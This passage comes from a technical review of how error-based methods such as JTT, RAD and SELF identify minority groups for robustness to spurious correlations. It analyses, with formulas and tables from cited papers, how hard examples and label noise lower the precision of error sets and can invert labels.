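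*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) limits the identification model in a different way. Its method, RAD (Regularized Annotation of Domains), needs only the final network's features. It fits a linear classifier to them with a heavy ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A classifier that can use only a few features should keep the spurious ones if the data is imbalanced. RAD marks the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority, then refits the last layer on all the examples, giving the marked ones more weight.

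Stromberg and colleagues compared the ℓ1 penalty with the more common ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them. They changed the penalty only in the identification model and kept an ℓ1 penalty in the refitting step. CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the spurious attribute, and CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

| Penalty on the identification model | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
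|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 94.1% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 81.6% |
| ℓ2 | 94.0% | 92.2% | 68.4% | 51.2% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. The Waterbirds result is little evidence about finding a minority group, because its held-out data is already balanced across backgrounds. The CivilComments gain may come largely from balancing the classes. A heavily regularized classifier tends to predict the common class, so most of its errors are on the rare class. Liu and colleagues noted that balancing the labels alone matches group DRO on that dataset.

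CelebA is the best evidence for RAD. Refitting with class weights alone gave 73.9% accuracy, RAD gave 83.5%, and weighting with true group labels gave 86.1%, so RAD closed 79% of the gap between class and group weights. Because these are final accuracies, they do not directly show that the ℓ1 penalty raised recall, but that is the most natural explanation.

In the same experiments, Stromberg and colleagues' own implementation of SELF's error-based version also reached 83.5% on CelebA. On CMNIST it reached 92.0%, compared with 91.9% for class weighting and 94.1% for RAD. Both RAD and SELF still use group labels on a held-out set to choose their settings, and error-based selection assumes that the class labels are correct.

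### How often networks learn the shortcut first

All of these methods need a stage or version of the model that relies on the shortcut more than on the core feature. *Complexity Matters* tests how generally this reliance occurs, using artificial data in which the difficulty of each feature can be adjusted. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. A function of some positions determines the label, and a function of other positions is the spurious attribute, which matches the label with probability λ.

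The experiments use parity and staircase functions. A parity function multiplies its positions together, so learning only some of them does not reduce a network's error, and longer parities are much harder to learn. A staircase function depends on a sum in which each term extends the one before (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on), so a network can learn it one term at a time.

When the spurious attribute was a short parity and the core feature a long one, the network learned the spurious attribute in a burst early in training, and both JTT and SPARE found the minority. When the features were staircase functions, it learned both at the same time. The inferred minority never matched the true one well, and upsampling it did not improve worst-group accuracy. The same happened on a harder version of Domino, a dataset whose images each join two pictures, one with the core feature and one with the spurious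 attribute.

The match was scored with the Jaccard score, the number of examples that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The best scores on the staircase and Domino data were below 0.5. A low score does not prove that a method will fail, because JTT works on Waterbirds with a score of 0.31. Its error set there shares about 117 pictures with the two minority groups, out of about 380 in at least one of the sets. The lack of any improvement after upsampling is stronger evidence of failure. SPARE also failed on the staircase and Domino data, which suggests that clustering outputs does not help when the network has no clear shortcut phase.

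The theory in *Complexity Matters* implies a condition much like the one from Yang and colleagues' theorem. For parity functions, the initial gradient is proportional to λ − 1/2 toward the spurious positions and to 1/2 toward the core positions. Each gradient is also multiplied by a term that shrinks quickly as the function gets longer. The ratio of λ − 1/2 to 1/2 is 2λ − 1, the same discount for weak correlation as in the worked example. A weakly correlated attribute can therefore have the larger initial gradient only if it is considerably simpler than the core feature.

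The shortcut phase also lasts longer when the spurious correlation is stronger. Once the network has fully learned the spurious attribute, the gradient toward the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This is 96% at λ = 0.6, 64% at 0.8, 36% at 0.9 and 19% at 0.95. In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature changed little until λ reached about 0.8 and then rose sharply. When the correlation is weak, there is therefore little or no time during which an identification model's errors identify the minority group.

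Even the long windows end. The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99 when it was trained on fresh data at every step, which rules out memorization. An error set taken then would be empty because the model had no errors left to fix. Real datasets are finite, so a network may run out of new examples long before that point.

*Complexity Matters* also reports that popular benchmarks tend to have spurious attributes that are much simpler than their core features. If so, the good results on Waterbirds and CelebA probably overstate how well error sets work elsewhere. Most results on these two datasets, including JTT's, also come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such networks often represent the core feature well from the start, and they were less affected by spurious attributes of varying difficulty.

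Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied the correlation on natural images. They added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with a different colour for each class. They trained a small network for 200 epochs and tested it on images without borders.

| Share of training images with their class's colour | Accuracy without borders |
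|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

The network still learned the objects fairly well when 80% of the borders matched, so its errors would be of little use for finding the images with the wrong border. At 100%, it performed at chance on images without borders, but no reweighting method could help because none of the training images had a wrong border.

Truong and Truong explain these results by the size of the network's weights, but their evidence is weak. They argue that shortcut solutions need large weights, and that weight decay (the ℓ2 penalty) gradually pulls the network toward solutions that use real features. If they are right, their explanation might help predict when an identification model is about to lose its shortcut. However, the paper is inconsistent about which kind of solution has the larger weights. Accuracy without borders was 58–69%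 with very little weight decay, against 55–58% at the moderate levels where they expect the switch. The predicted relationship between weight decay and the time of the switch did not appear either.

On Waterbirds, they saw no switch. A small network trained from scratch for 100 epochs had a worst-group test accuracy between 7.2% and 9.3% at every level of weight decay. A shortcut can therefore last, but an error set might still miss the minority, because test accuracy does not measure how many training examples the network has memorized.

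Their CelebA experiment used a different task, classifying whether a person was smiling, with blond hair as the spurious attribute. With the lightest weight decay, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% and average accuracy was 90.9%. If the training errors followed the same pattern, the worst group would be only about 1.2 times as common in the error set as in the data, compared with 10.4 times for blond men in JTT's CelebA error set. Smiling is probably about as easy to learn as hair colour, so training did little to favour the shortcut. An error set from this model would consist mostly of examples that were hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious attribute.

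## Hard majority examples with correct labels

Some training examples are difficult for reasons unrelated to the spurious attribute. A sentence can be ambiguous, a branch can hide half of a bird, or an example can belong to a rare subtype that looks unlike the rest of its class. An identification model misclassifies many of these examples even though their labels are correct. Majority groups are so large that even a low rate of such errors can fill the error set with majority examples.

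Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for this with two classes. Let ρ be the share of training examples whose spurious attribute points to the right label, and suppose the model's predictions follow the attribute except on a fraction ε of examples. The model then misclassifies a fraction ε of the bias-aligned examples and 1 − ε of the bias-conflicting ones. The bias-conflicting share of the error set is

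$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

When the majority makes up ρ = 0.95 of the data, as in Waterbirds, and the model misclassifies a fraction ε = 0.02 of it, the minority's share of the error set is 72%. That share falls to 50% when ε equals 1 − ρ, the minority's share of the data, and to 32% when ε is 0.1. If the minority is only 1% of the data, a 1% error rate on the majority is enough for majority examples to make up half of the error set.

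### MultiNLI and CivilComments

MultiNLI has many generally difficult examples and a small worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word. This group makes up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of JTT's error set. Since the error set contains 67.1% of the group, it must contain about 30% of the whole training set. The third column below multiplies that 30% by the enrichment Liu and colleagues published for each group.

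| Group | Enrichment | Share of group misclassified | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral, negation | 2.2 | 67% | 67.9% |
| contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 41% | 77.0% |
| entailment, negation | 1.14 | 35% | 80.4% |
| neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 33% | 81.8% |
| entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 22% | 86.1% |
| contradiction, negation | 0.19 | 6% | 94.5% |

Only the last row shows the shortcut clearly. The model has learned to predict contradiction when a pair contains a negation word, so it rarely misses contradictions that contain one. But it misses between a fifth and two fifths of the pairs with no negation word, where the shortcut gives little help. The error set is so large that the worst group could make up at most 3.3% of it, even if the model had misclassified every member of that group.

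On MultiNLI, JTT used an upweight factor of 6, which raised the worst group's share of the training weight from 1.0% to about 1.7%, compared with an increase from 1.2% to 16.2% on Waterbirds. A larger factor would not have helped much, because the group makes up only 2.2% of the error set and its share of the training weight can't exceed that. JTT still raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points, probably because it increased the weight of neutral pairs relative to contradictions by a factor of about 3.4 among pairs with negation. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points.

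CivilComments also has a low precision, 7.8%, but for a different reason. The identification model's error set contains nearly all the toxic comments and few others. All eight groups of toxic comments, one for each demographic identity mentioned, have an enrichment of about 8.5, and all eight non-toxic groups are below 0.1, so the model misclassified about 96% of these toxic comments and under 1% of the non-toxic ones.

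Upweighting an error set made up mostly of toxic comments did little harm, because toxic comments are rare and giving them more weight is useful in itself. An upweight factor of 6 raises the error set from about 11% to 43% of the training weight, which brings the classes close to balance. Worst-group accuracy reached 69.3%, compared with 57.4% for ERM and 69.9% for group DRO. But the error set missed the examples that conflict with the spurious correlation between identity mentions and toxicity. ERM correctly classified only 74.6% of non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, yet almost none of these comments entered the error set.

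### Training on whatever is currently hardest

CVaR DRO, named after a risk measure called conditional value at risk, skips the identification model. At every step it minimizes the average loss on the worst-fitted fraction α of the training examples:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{worst } \alpha n} \ell_i(\theta)$$

If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, this quantity is an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so reducing it limits the loss on every group. But the bound can be very loose, because the worst-fitted examples can be a mixture of hard examples from every group, with a higher loss than the minority group's.

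| Dataset | α | Share of worst group that CVaR DRO upweights | Same for JTT | ERM, worst group | CVaR DRO, worst group | JTT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | varies, at times only 20% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 0.00852 | 13% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 0.5 | falls steadily during training | 67.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 0.5 | not reported | 96.9% | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% |

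On CelebA, α equaled the size of the smallest group, so the upweighted set could have held all 1,387 blond men. It held only about 180 of them, along with about 1,200 other faces. Its precision was slightly higher than JTT's, but its recall was far lower. Average accuracy was also 13 points lower than ERM's.

On Waterbirds, CVaR DRO upweights a fifth of the training set, or 959 pictures. Liu and colleagues report that waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of these during training. The upper figure cannot be right for the full 959, since the training set has only 56 such pictures, which is at most 5.8%. On MultiNLI, CVaR DRO upweights half of the data, so it can at most double the worst group's weight, and it did no better than ERM.

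JTT also loses much of its advantage if it follows current errors. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by repeatedly replacing the error set with the final model's mistakes, retuning the other settings for each update frequency. Replacing the set every 30 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.8%, close to the result for every 50 epochs, but more frequent updates gave at most 77.1%. Average accuracy also fell, from 93.1% with updates every 50 epochs to 89.2% with updates every 10.

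The likely cause is that successful training removes the minority from the error set. Suppose the final model misclassifies only five of the 56 waterbirds on land, but also 3% of the landbirds on land because the new weights favour waterbirds. The error set then contains five waterbirds on land and 105 landbirds on land. After upweighting by 100, waterbirds make up 3.8% of the weight among pictures with land backgrounds, compared with 56% with the original error set. The background predicts the label again, and the network can relearn the shortcut before the next update of the error set.

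Minority examples then return to the error set too late to help much, and the weights swing back and forth. Updating every 50 epochs did no harm, perhaps because early stopping selected a model from before or soon after the first update.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found similar instability on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With CVaR DRO, average and worst-group accuracy were lower than with ERM and fluctuated during training. The team then repeatedly removed the 200 examples with the highest ERM loss and retrained, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. CVaR DRO became accurate and stable on the rest.

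This shows that the hardest examples caused the problem, but not whether they were ambiguous, mislabelled or minority examples, since the procedure would remove all three. The proposed remedy, DORO, doesn't distinguish between them either. It ignores a small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR DRO to the rest, so it may discard minority examples if they have the highest losses.

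### Telling hard, bias-conflicting and mislabelled examples apart

Hard but correctly labelled examples, mislabelled examples and bias-conflicting examples can all have a high loss early in training. They differ more in how they relate to the rest of the data. A hard but correctly labelled example has neighbours with the same label, though they may be hard too. A mislabelled example has many neighbours with a different label. A bias-conflicting example shares its core feature with its own class and its spurious attribute with another class.

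Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, used these differences to build a test. They trained a network on half of the data until it fitted every example, then continued training on only the other half. For each example in the first half, they recorded when the network learned it and when, if ever, the network began to misclassify it permanently.

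- Mislabelled examples were learned late and forgotten quickly.
- Examples of a complex kind were also learned late, but mostly not forgotten. When the team mixed handwritten digits with the harder CIFAR-10 photos, many of the photos took as long to learn as mislabelled examples did, and only forgetting separated the two.
- Examples of rare subtypes were learned late and forgotten slowly. In a version of CIFAR-100 whose classes each had five subtypes of 32 to 500 pictures, learning time closely followed the size of the subtype, while forgetting time hardly did.

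On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped, forgetting time identified the flipped examples with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for learning time. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one.) An analysis of a linear model explains the pattern. The second half of the data contains many correctly labelled neighbours of a mislabelled example, which pull its prediction toward the right class, but almost no examples similar to a rare one, so the rare example's prediction only drifts.

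However, bias-conflicting examples may behave like mislabelled ones in this test. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue backgrounds were among the first examples it forgot. This makes sense if the network relies on the background, since the second half of the data has many horses on grass, which would teach it to label a plane on grass as a horse. The evidence is a selection of pictures, not a measured rate, but it suggests that discarding quickly forgotten examples could discard the minority too.

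Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, separate hard from mislabelled examples within a single training run. In medical images, they found that a hard, correctly labelled skin lesion and a mislabelled one had nearly identical curves of prediction entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. However, predictions for hard examples switched between matching the label and not matching it, while predictions for mislabelled examples mostly disagreed with the label throughout training. Their score adds up entropy over training, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. They did not test the score on bias-conflicting examples. A model with a strong shortcut would also disagree with those labels for a long time, so the score might well flag them as mislabelled.

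### How far difficulty alone can go

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested difficulty scores on ten datasets with known spurious attributes. They ranked the training examples by score, kept a subset (a coreset), and trained a new network on it. One score, EL2N, is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the true label. It ranked bias-conflicting examples above bias-aligned ones much more often than chance on all five datasets in their main comparison.

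The networks trained on the hardest examples were still not reliably better. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, with the classes balanced as far as possible.

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
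| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

The hardest examples help on the first two datasets, where the spurious attributes were added artificially and difficulty mostly reflects them, but hurt on the two text datasets. On CelebA, class balancing keeps all the blond faces because there are too few to fill half of the subset, so the ranking mainly decides which non-blond faces stay. The hardest of these probably look nearly blond, and a network trained on them may learn to classify ambiguous faces as non-blond, including those of blond men.

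Difficulty also matters within groups. Dharmasiri and colleagues picked the same number of examples from each group in Waterbirds and the car-image dataset UrbanCars, either at random or by taking the hardest. In small subsets, training on the hardest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on random ones, even though the groups were balanced. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several cases where training on the hardest had failed badly.

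This is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues that swapping error-set members for random examples of the same group changes almost nothing. JTT keeps the rest of the training set, so a few odd examples do not have to represent their whole group, whereas in a small subset they do.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that one score cannot measure the difficulty of both an example's spurious feature and its core feature, so they compute two. They train one network that puts increasing weight on the examples it already fits well, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. They then train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its outputs, which leaves it to learn what the shortcut does not explain. An example's average loss over training measures the difficulty of its spurious feature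 in the first network and of its core feature in the second.

The method fills the training subset first with examples whose spurious feature is misleading, then with others spread evenly over core-feature difficulty. A hard-to-classify bird on its usual background should therefore no longer be mistaken for a minority example. The next table compares worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of the data with that of class-balanced ERM trained on all of it.

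| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% by EL2N | 10% chosen with two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, a single score works nearly as well as two, so this dataset provides little evidence on whether separating the two kinds of difficulty helps. On MetaShift and UrbanCars, training on the hardest tenth of the data works much worse than training on a random tenth, and using the two scores beats training on all the data. These results are the clearest evidence so far that the separation is worthwhile, although all four datasets consist of images and have a known, fairly simple spurious attribute.

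### Looking for errors that have something in common

Another approach looks for groups of errors that share a feature, since random hard examples should not form such groups. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a grouping network and a classifier against each other. The grouping network assigns each training example a probability of belonging to each of several groups, and is trained to maximize the loss of the worst group. The classifier is trained to minimize that loss.

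The grouping network takes as input features of the example, its label and an ERM model's predictions. Those predictions come from models that were not trained on the example, because a large network fits its training data. The grouping network cannot select the examples with the highest losses, as CVaR DRO does, unless it can distinguish them using its inputs.

The table shows accuracy on one known worst group per dataset. No method except group DRO had group labels, even for choosing settings.

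| Dataset | ERM | JTT | AGRO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 75.8% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| CivilComments | 58.3% | 40.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| CelebA | 39.6% | 75.8% | 69.2% | 86.8% |

JTT fell below ERM on three of the four datasets. Even when Paranjape and colleagues used group labels to choose the MultiNLI checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, which should prevent this, JTT reached only 74.3%, against 78.0% for ERM. They used newer pretrained models than Liu and colleagues, and a stronger ERM baseline may leave an error set with fewer minority examples and more that are simply hard.

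An ablation on MultiNLI measured how much each part of the method contributes. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%. Clustering examples by their features alone and training on the clusters gave 74.1%, and clustering that also used the model's errors gave 76.8%. The adversarial search raised this to 79.2%, and features from a general pretrained model raised it to 80.6%. The errors therefore carry information about the groups, but using it seems to require a model of what the errors have in common.

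In a small human study, annotators saw four members of a group and picked the fifth from two candidates. They were right 70.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. One group consisted of contradictions based on antonyms, a plausible shortcut that nobody had specified in advance.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the search more directly, by allowing only groups that a simple rule can describe. In its experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, the 10% of examples with the most weight had higher precision for the minority than JTT, with similar recall late in training. The method works only if the minority is simple to describe.

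Garg and colleagues instead build the split into the classifier. Their network starts with one output per class. It then divides each class into examples it got right and examples it got wrong, gives each part its own output, and repeats. The branches for misclassified examples collected 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a coloured patch in a medical dataset. These are recall figures, so they do not show how many hard majority examples ended up in the same branches.

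Tools for finding weaknesses in a finished model have the same problem. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks clusters of errors by how consistently their members are misclassified and how close together they lie, because some clusters are only noisy failures. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies toxicity classification, a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a suspected group.

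### When the extra weight is wasted and when it does harm

Upweighting by a factor λ multiplies the total weight of group g by 1 + (λ − 1)e_g, where e_g is the share of the group that the first model misclassified. A minority group competes mainly with the majority group that has the same spurious attribute but a different label. For waterbirds on land, this is landbirds on land. Their relative weight changes by

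$$\frac{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e_{\text{minority}}}{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e_{\text{majority}}}$$

Upweighting the first model's errors makes the shortcut less useful as long as the minority has a higher error rate than the majority, although some of the extra weight is wasted on hard majority examples. If the majority has the higher error rate, upweighting strengthens the shortcut. This can happen when the first model has memorized the minority, or when the majority contains a difficult subtype.

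Kumar's results show that false positives can still do harm, although Kumar says they do little. About 39 of the 76 flagged waterbirds were on land, but only about 130 of the 385 flagged landbirds were on water. Hard landbirds on land took up most of the weight meant for landbirds on water. As expected from these counts, accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land, 82% of the gain with true group labels, but by only 3.2 points on landbirds on water, 27% of the corresponding gain.

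The loss of accuracy is smaller if the network first learns from all the data. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), BERT, a pretrained language model, trained first on all of MultiNLI and then only on the examples that a much simpler model had learned and forgotten. Its accuracy improved on HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts in this task, and dropped only slightly on MultiNLI.

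Better weights do not guarantee better accuracy, however. Sagawa and colleagues used true group labels to give every group equal weight, so hard majority examples could not be mistaken for minority ones. This worked well on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on MultiNLI both average and worst-group accuracy fell below ERM's. They suggest that training fitted the rare group very closely at the expense of the others. JTT might therefore have done worse on MultiNLI with a perfectly precise error set and a large upweight factor than it did with its imprecise set.

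## Mislabelled examples in the error set

Mislabelled examples usually enter the error set because the first model predicts their true class, unlike hard majority examples, which it gets wrong. Suppose a photo of a sparrow in a forest is labelled "waterbird". If the first model correctly predicts "landbird", its prediction does not match the label, so JTT adds the photo to the error set and shows it to the final model up to 100 times with the wrong label.

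### How wrong labels enter the error set

Suppose each training label has the same probability η of being wrong (symmetric label noise), and the identification model predicts the true label as often as it would without noise. With two classes, a flipped label turns a correct prediction into an apparent error and a real error into an apparent success. If ē is the model's error rate on the true labels, the mislabelled share of the error set is

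$$\frac{\eta\,(1-\bar{e})}{\eta\,(1-\bar{e}) + (1-\eta)\,\bar{e}}$$

Half of the error set is mislabelled when the label noise rate η equals the first model's error rate ē. On Waterbirds, JTT's identification model misclassified about 257 of 4,795 pictures, or 5.4%, so a noise rate of 5.4% would make half of its error set mislabelled. A more accurate first model reaches that point at a lower noise rate.

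The next table applies this to the Waterbirds error set. All the figures are calculations from the counts given earlier, not measurements.

| Noise rate | Size of error set | Mislabelled share | Correctly labelled waterbirds on land | Precision for waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 257 | 0% | 49 | 19% |
| 10% | 685 | 66% | 44 | 6.4% |
| 20% | 1,113 | 82% | 39 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 1,541 | 88% | 34 | 2.2% |

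About 97% of the mislabelled pictures in these sets come from the two bias-aligned groups, because those groups contain nearly all the pictures the model gets right. At 10% noise, the error set would contain about 350 mislabelled landbirds on land, eight times the number of correctly labelled waterbirds on land. By the same calculation for CelebA, 10% noise would lower the precision for blond men from 9.4% to 4.3%, and 30% noise would lower it to 1.7%.

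Label noise also removes minority examples from the error set. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" has the label that the shortcut predicts, so the model appears to classify it correctly. In the final training it counts as another landbird on land, which strengthens the shortcut. At 30% noise, about 15 of the 49 waterbirds on land would leave the error set this way.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, prove a related result for any method that picks the examples with the largest errors. Their setting is a linear model with two classes, in which every input feature carries some information about the class. Among the fraction θ of examples with the largest errors, the mislabelled share is at least

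$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\eta}{\theta}\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the number of input features and C does not depend on d. With many features, the model predicts the true label almost every time, so almost all of its apparent errors are wrong labels. At 10% noise, the worst-fitted tenth of the data is then almost entirely mislabelled, as is at least half of the worst-fitted fifth.

### When upweighting inverts the labels

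Mislabelled examples lower the error set's precision, which wastes extra weight. They also train the final model on wrong labels, and with enough weight these can outweigh the correct ones.

Consider a majority group of N examples that the identification model classifies almost perfectly. About ηN of them have wrong labels and enter the error set, where each one counts λ times. The other (1 − η)N have correct labels and count once each. The wrong labels carry more total weight when

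$$\lambda\,\eta N > (1-\eta) N, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \lambda > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

The threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. By the same condition, the upweighting factors that Liu and colleagues selected become dangerous at a noise rate of 1% for Waterbirds (a factor of 100), 2% for CelebA (50) and 14% for the two text datasets (6). The strong upweighting that makes JTT work on clean image data therefore also makes it unable to tolerate more than a very small share of wrong labels.

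For groups that the first model often misclassifies, the calculation has to include the correctly labelled examples that also receive extra weight. If the model's error rate on the group's true labels is e, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones when

$$\eta\,\big[1 + (\lambda-1)(1-e)\big] > (1-\eta)\,\big[1 + (\lambda-1)\,e\big]$$

For a large upweight factor, this simplifies to e < η. JTT then inverts the labels of every group on which the identification model's error rate is below the noise rate, and leaves the other groups' labels mostly correct. The next table shows the calculated result for Waterbirds with a factor of 50.

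| Group | Error rate of first model | Weight on true label, 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| Waterbird on water | 13% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Landbird on water | 37% | 84% | 71% | 58% |
| Waterbird on land | 87.5% | 98% | 96% | 93% |

At 20% label noise, most birds on their usual background in the weighted data carry the other class's label, while the labels of the two minority groups stay mostly right. A network can fit both patterns with one simple rule that reverses the original shortcut, predicting landbird on water and waterbird on land.

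MultiNLI should be less prone to inversion, since its identification model misclassifies more than a fifth of most groups even without noise. CivilComments is closer to Waterbirds because the model misclassifies under 1% of non-toxic comments, but its smaller factor of 6 means that inversion would take more noise.

### What happened to JTT and Learning from Failure

Oh and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. For JTT, they added the error set to the training data 50 times on both datasets. They also tested *Learning from Failure*, which trains its two networks side by side.

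| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | worst group | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | average | 96.9% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | worst group | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | average | 86.5% | 67.0% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | worst group | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
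| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | average | 94.7% | 91.4% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | ERM | worst group | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | average | 95.2% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| CelebA | JTT | worst group | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | JTT | average | 91.5% | 81.0% | 35.7% | 25.8% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | worst group | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
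| CelebA | Learning from Failure | average | 87.1% | 21.7% | 8.9% | 23.6% |

JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise is 10.7%, while random guessing between two classes would give about 50%. A model can score this far below chance only if it has learned to distinguish the classes but swaps them. Reversing its predictions would give 89.3%, the same as ERM at that noise level. This is strong evidence that the labels were inverted and not merely diluted.

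The calculation fits less well at 10% noise. It predicts that landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the training data, should have inverted labels, but JTT still had an average accuracy of 67.0% on Waterbirds and 81.0% on CelebA. One possible reason is that Oh and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and that version may come from an epoch before the inversion took effect. Another is that an identification model trained on noisy labels probably makes more real errors on the majority, which adds correctly labelled majority examples to the error set.

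The CelebA results also varied widely between runs. At 20% noise, JTT's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others still worked. JTT is therefore unreliable near the threshold, even when its mean accuracy looks acceptable.

*Learning from Failure* collapsed on CelebA at only 10% noise, where JTT lost just seven points. Noise hardly changed its results on Waterbirds, but it also improved little on ERM there. Its weights compare the losses of the two networks, so they single out mislabelled examples only while the first network has not fitted them. On Waterbirds, Oh and colleagues gave that network a loss almost identical to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The network may have memorized the 4,795 images, including the wrong labels, so that the weights no longer singled out any of them. Memorizing CelebA would take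 longer because it has 34 times as many images. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Oh and colleagues showed the inversion more directly with a small artificial dataset of 1,000 majority points and five minority points. They gave each point a random label with a probability of 20% and added JTT's error set 30 times. JTT learned a boundary that suited the minority and ignored the majority completely. Even if only 10% of the labels were wrong, the 100 or so mislabelled points would count as 3,000, while the correctly labelled majority points would count as about 900 and the whole minority as 150.

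Artificial flips are simpler than the errors in real data, so the same paper also studied data with natural measurement noise. The task is to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and the groups are individual drugs or proteins. JTT does not apply directly because the target is a number, so the team instead repeated the 500 training examples with the highest loss. On one dataset, Davis, the worst group's mean squared error rose from 0.86 with ERM to 1.20. The standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.24, so the evidence of harm is only moderate, but there is no sign that the upweighting helped.

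### Methods that refit only the last layer

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues found similar collapses in RAD and SELF, the two methods that choose examples by error and refit only the last layer. The networks had learned their features from clean labels, and only the held-out data for refitting was noisy, so any loss of accuracy comes from the selection and refitting steps.

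The next table shows worst-group accuracy. Group weighting is a comparison method that refits the same layer on all the held-out data and uses the spurious attribute to give each group equal weight.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds | Group weighting | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
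| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | Group weighting | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |

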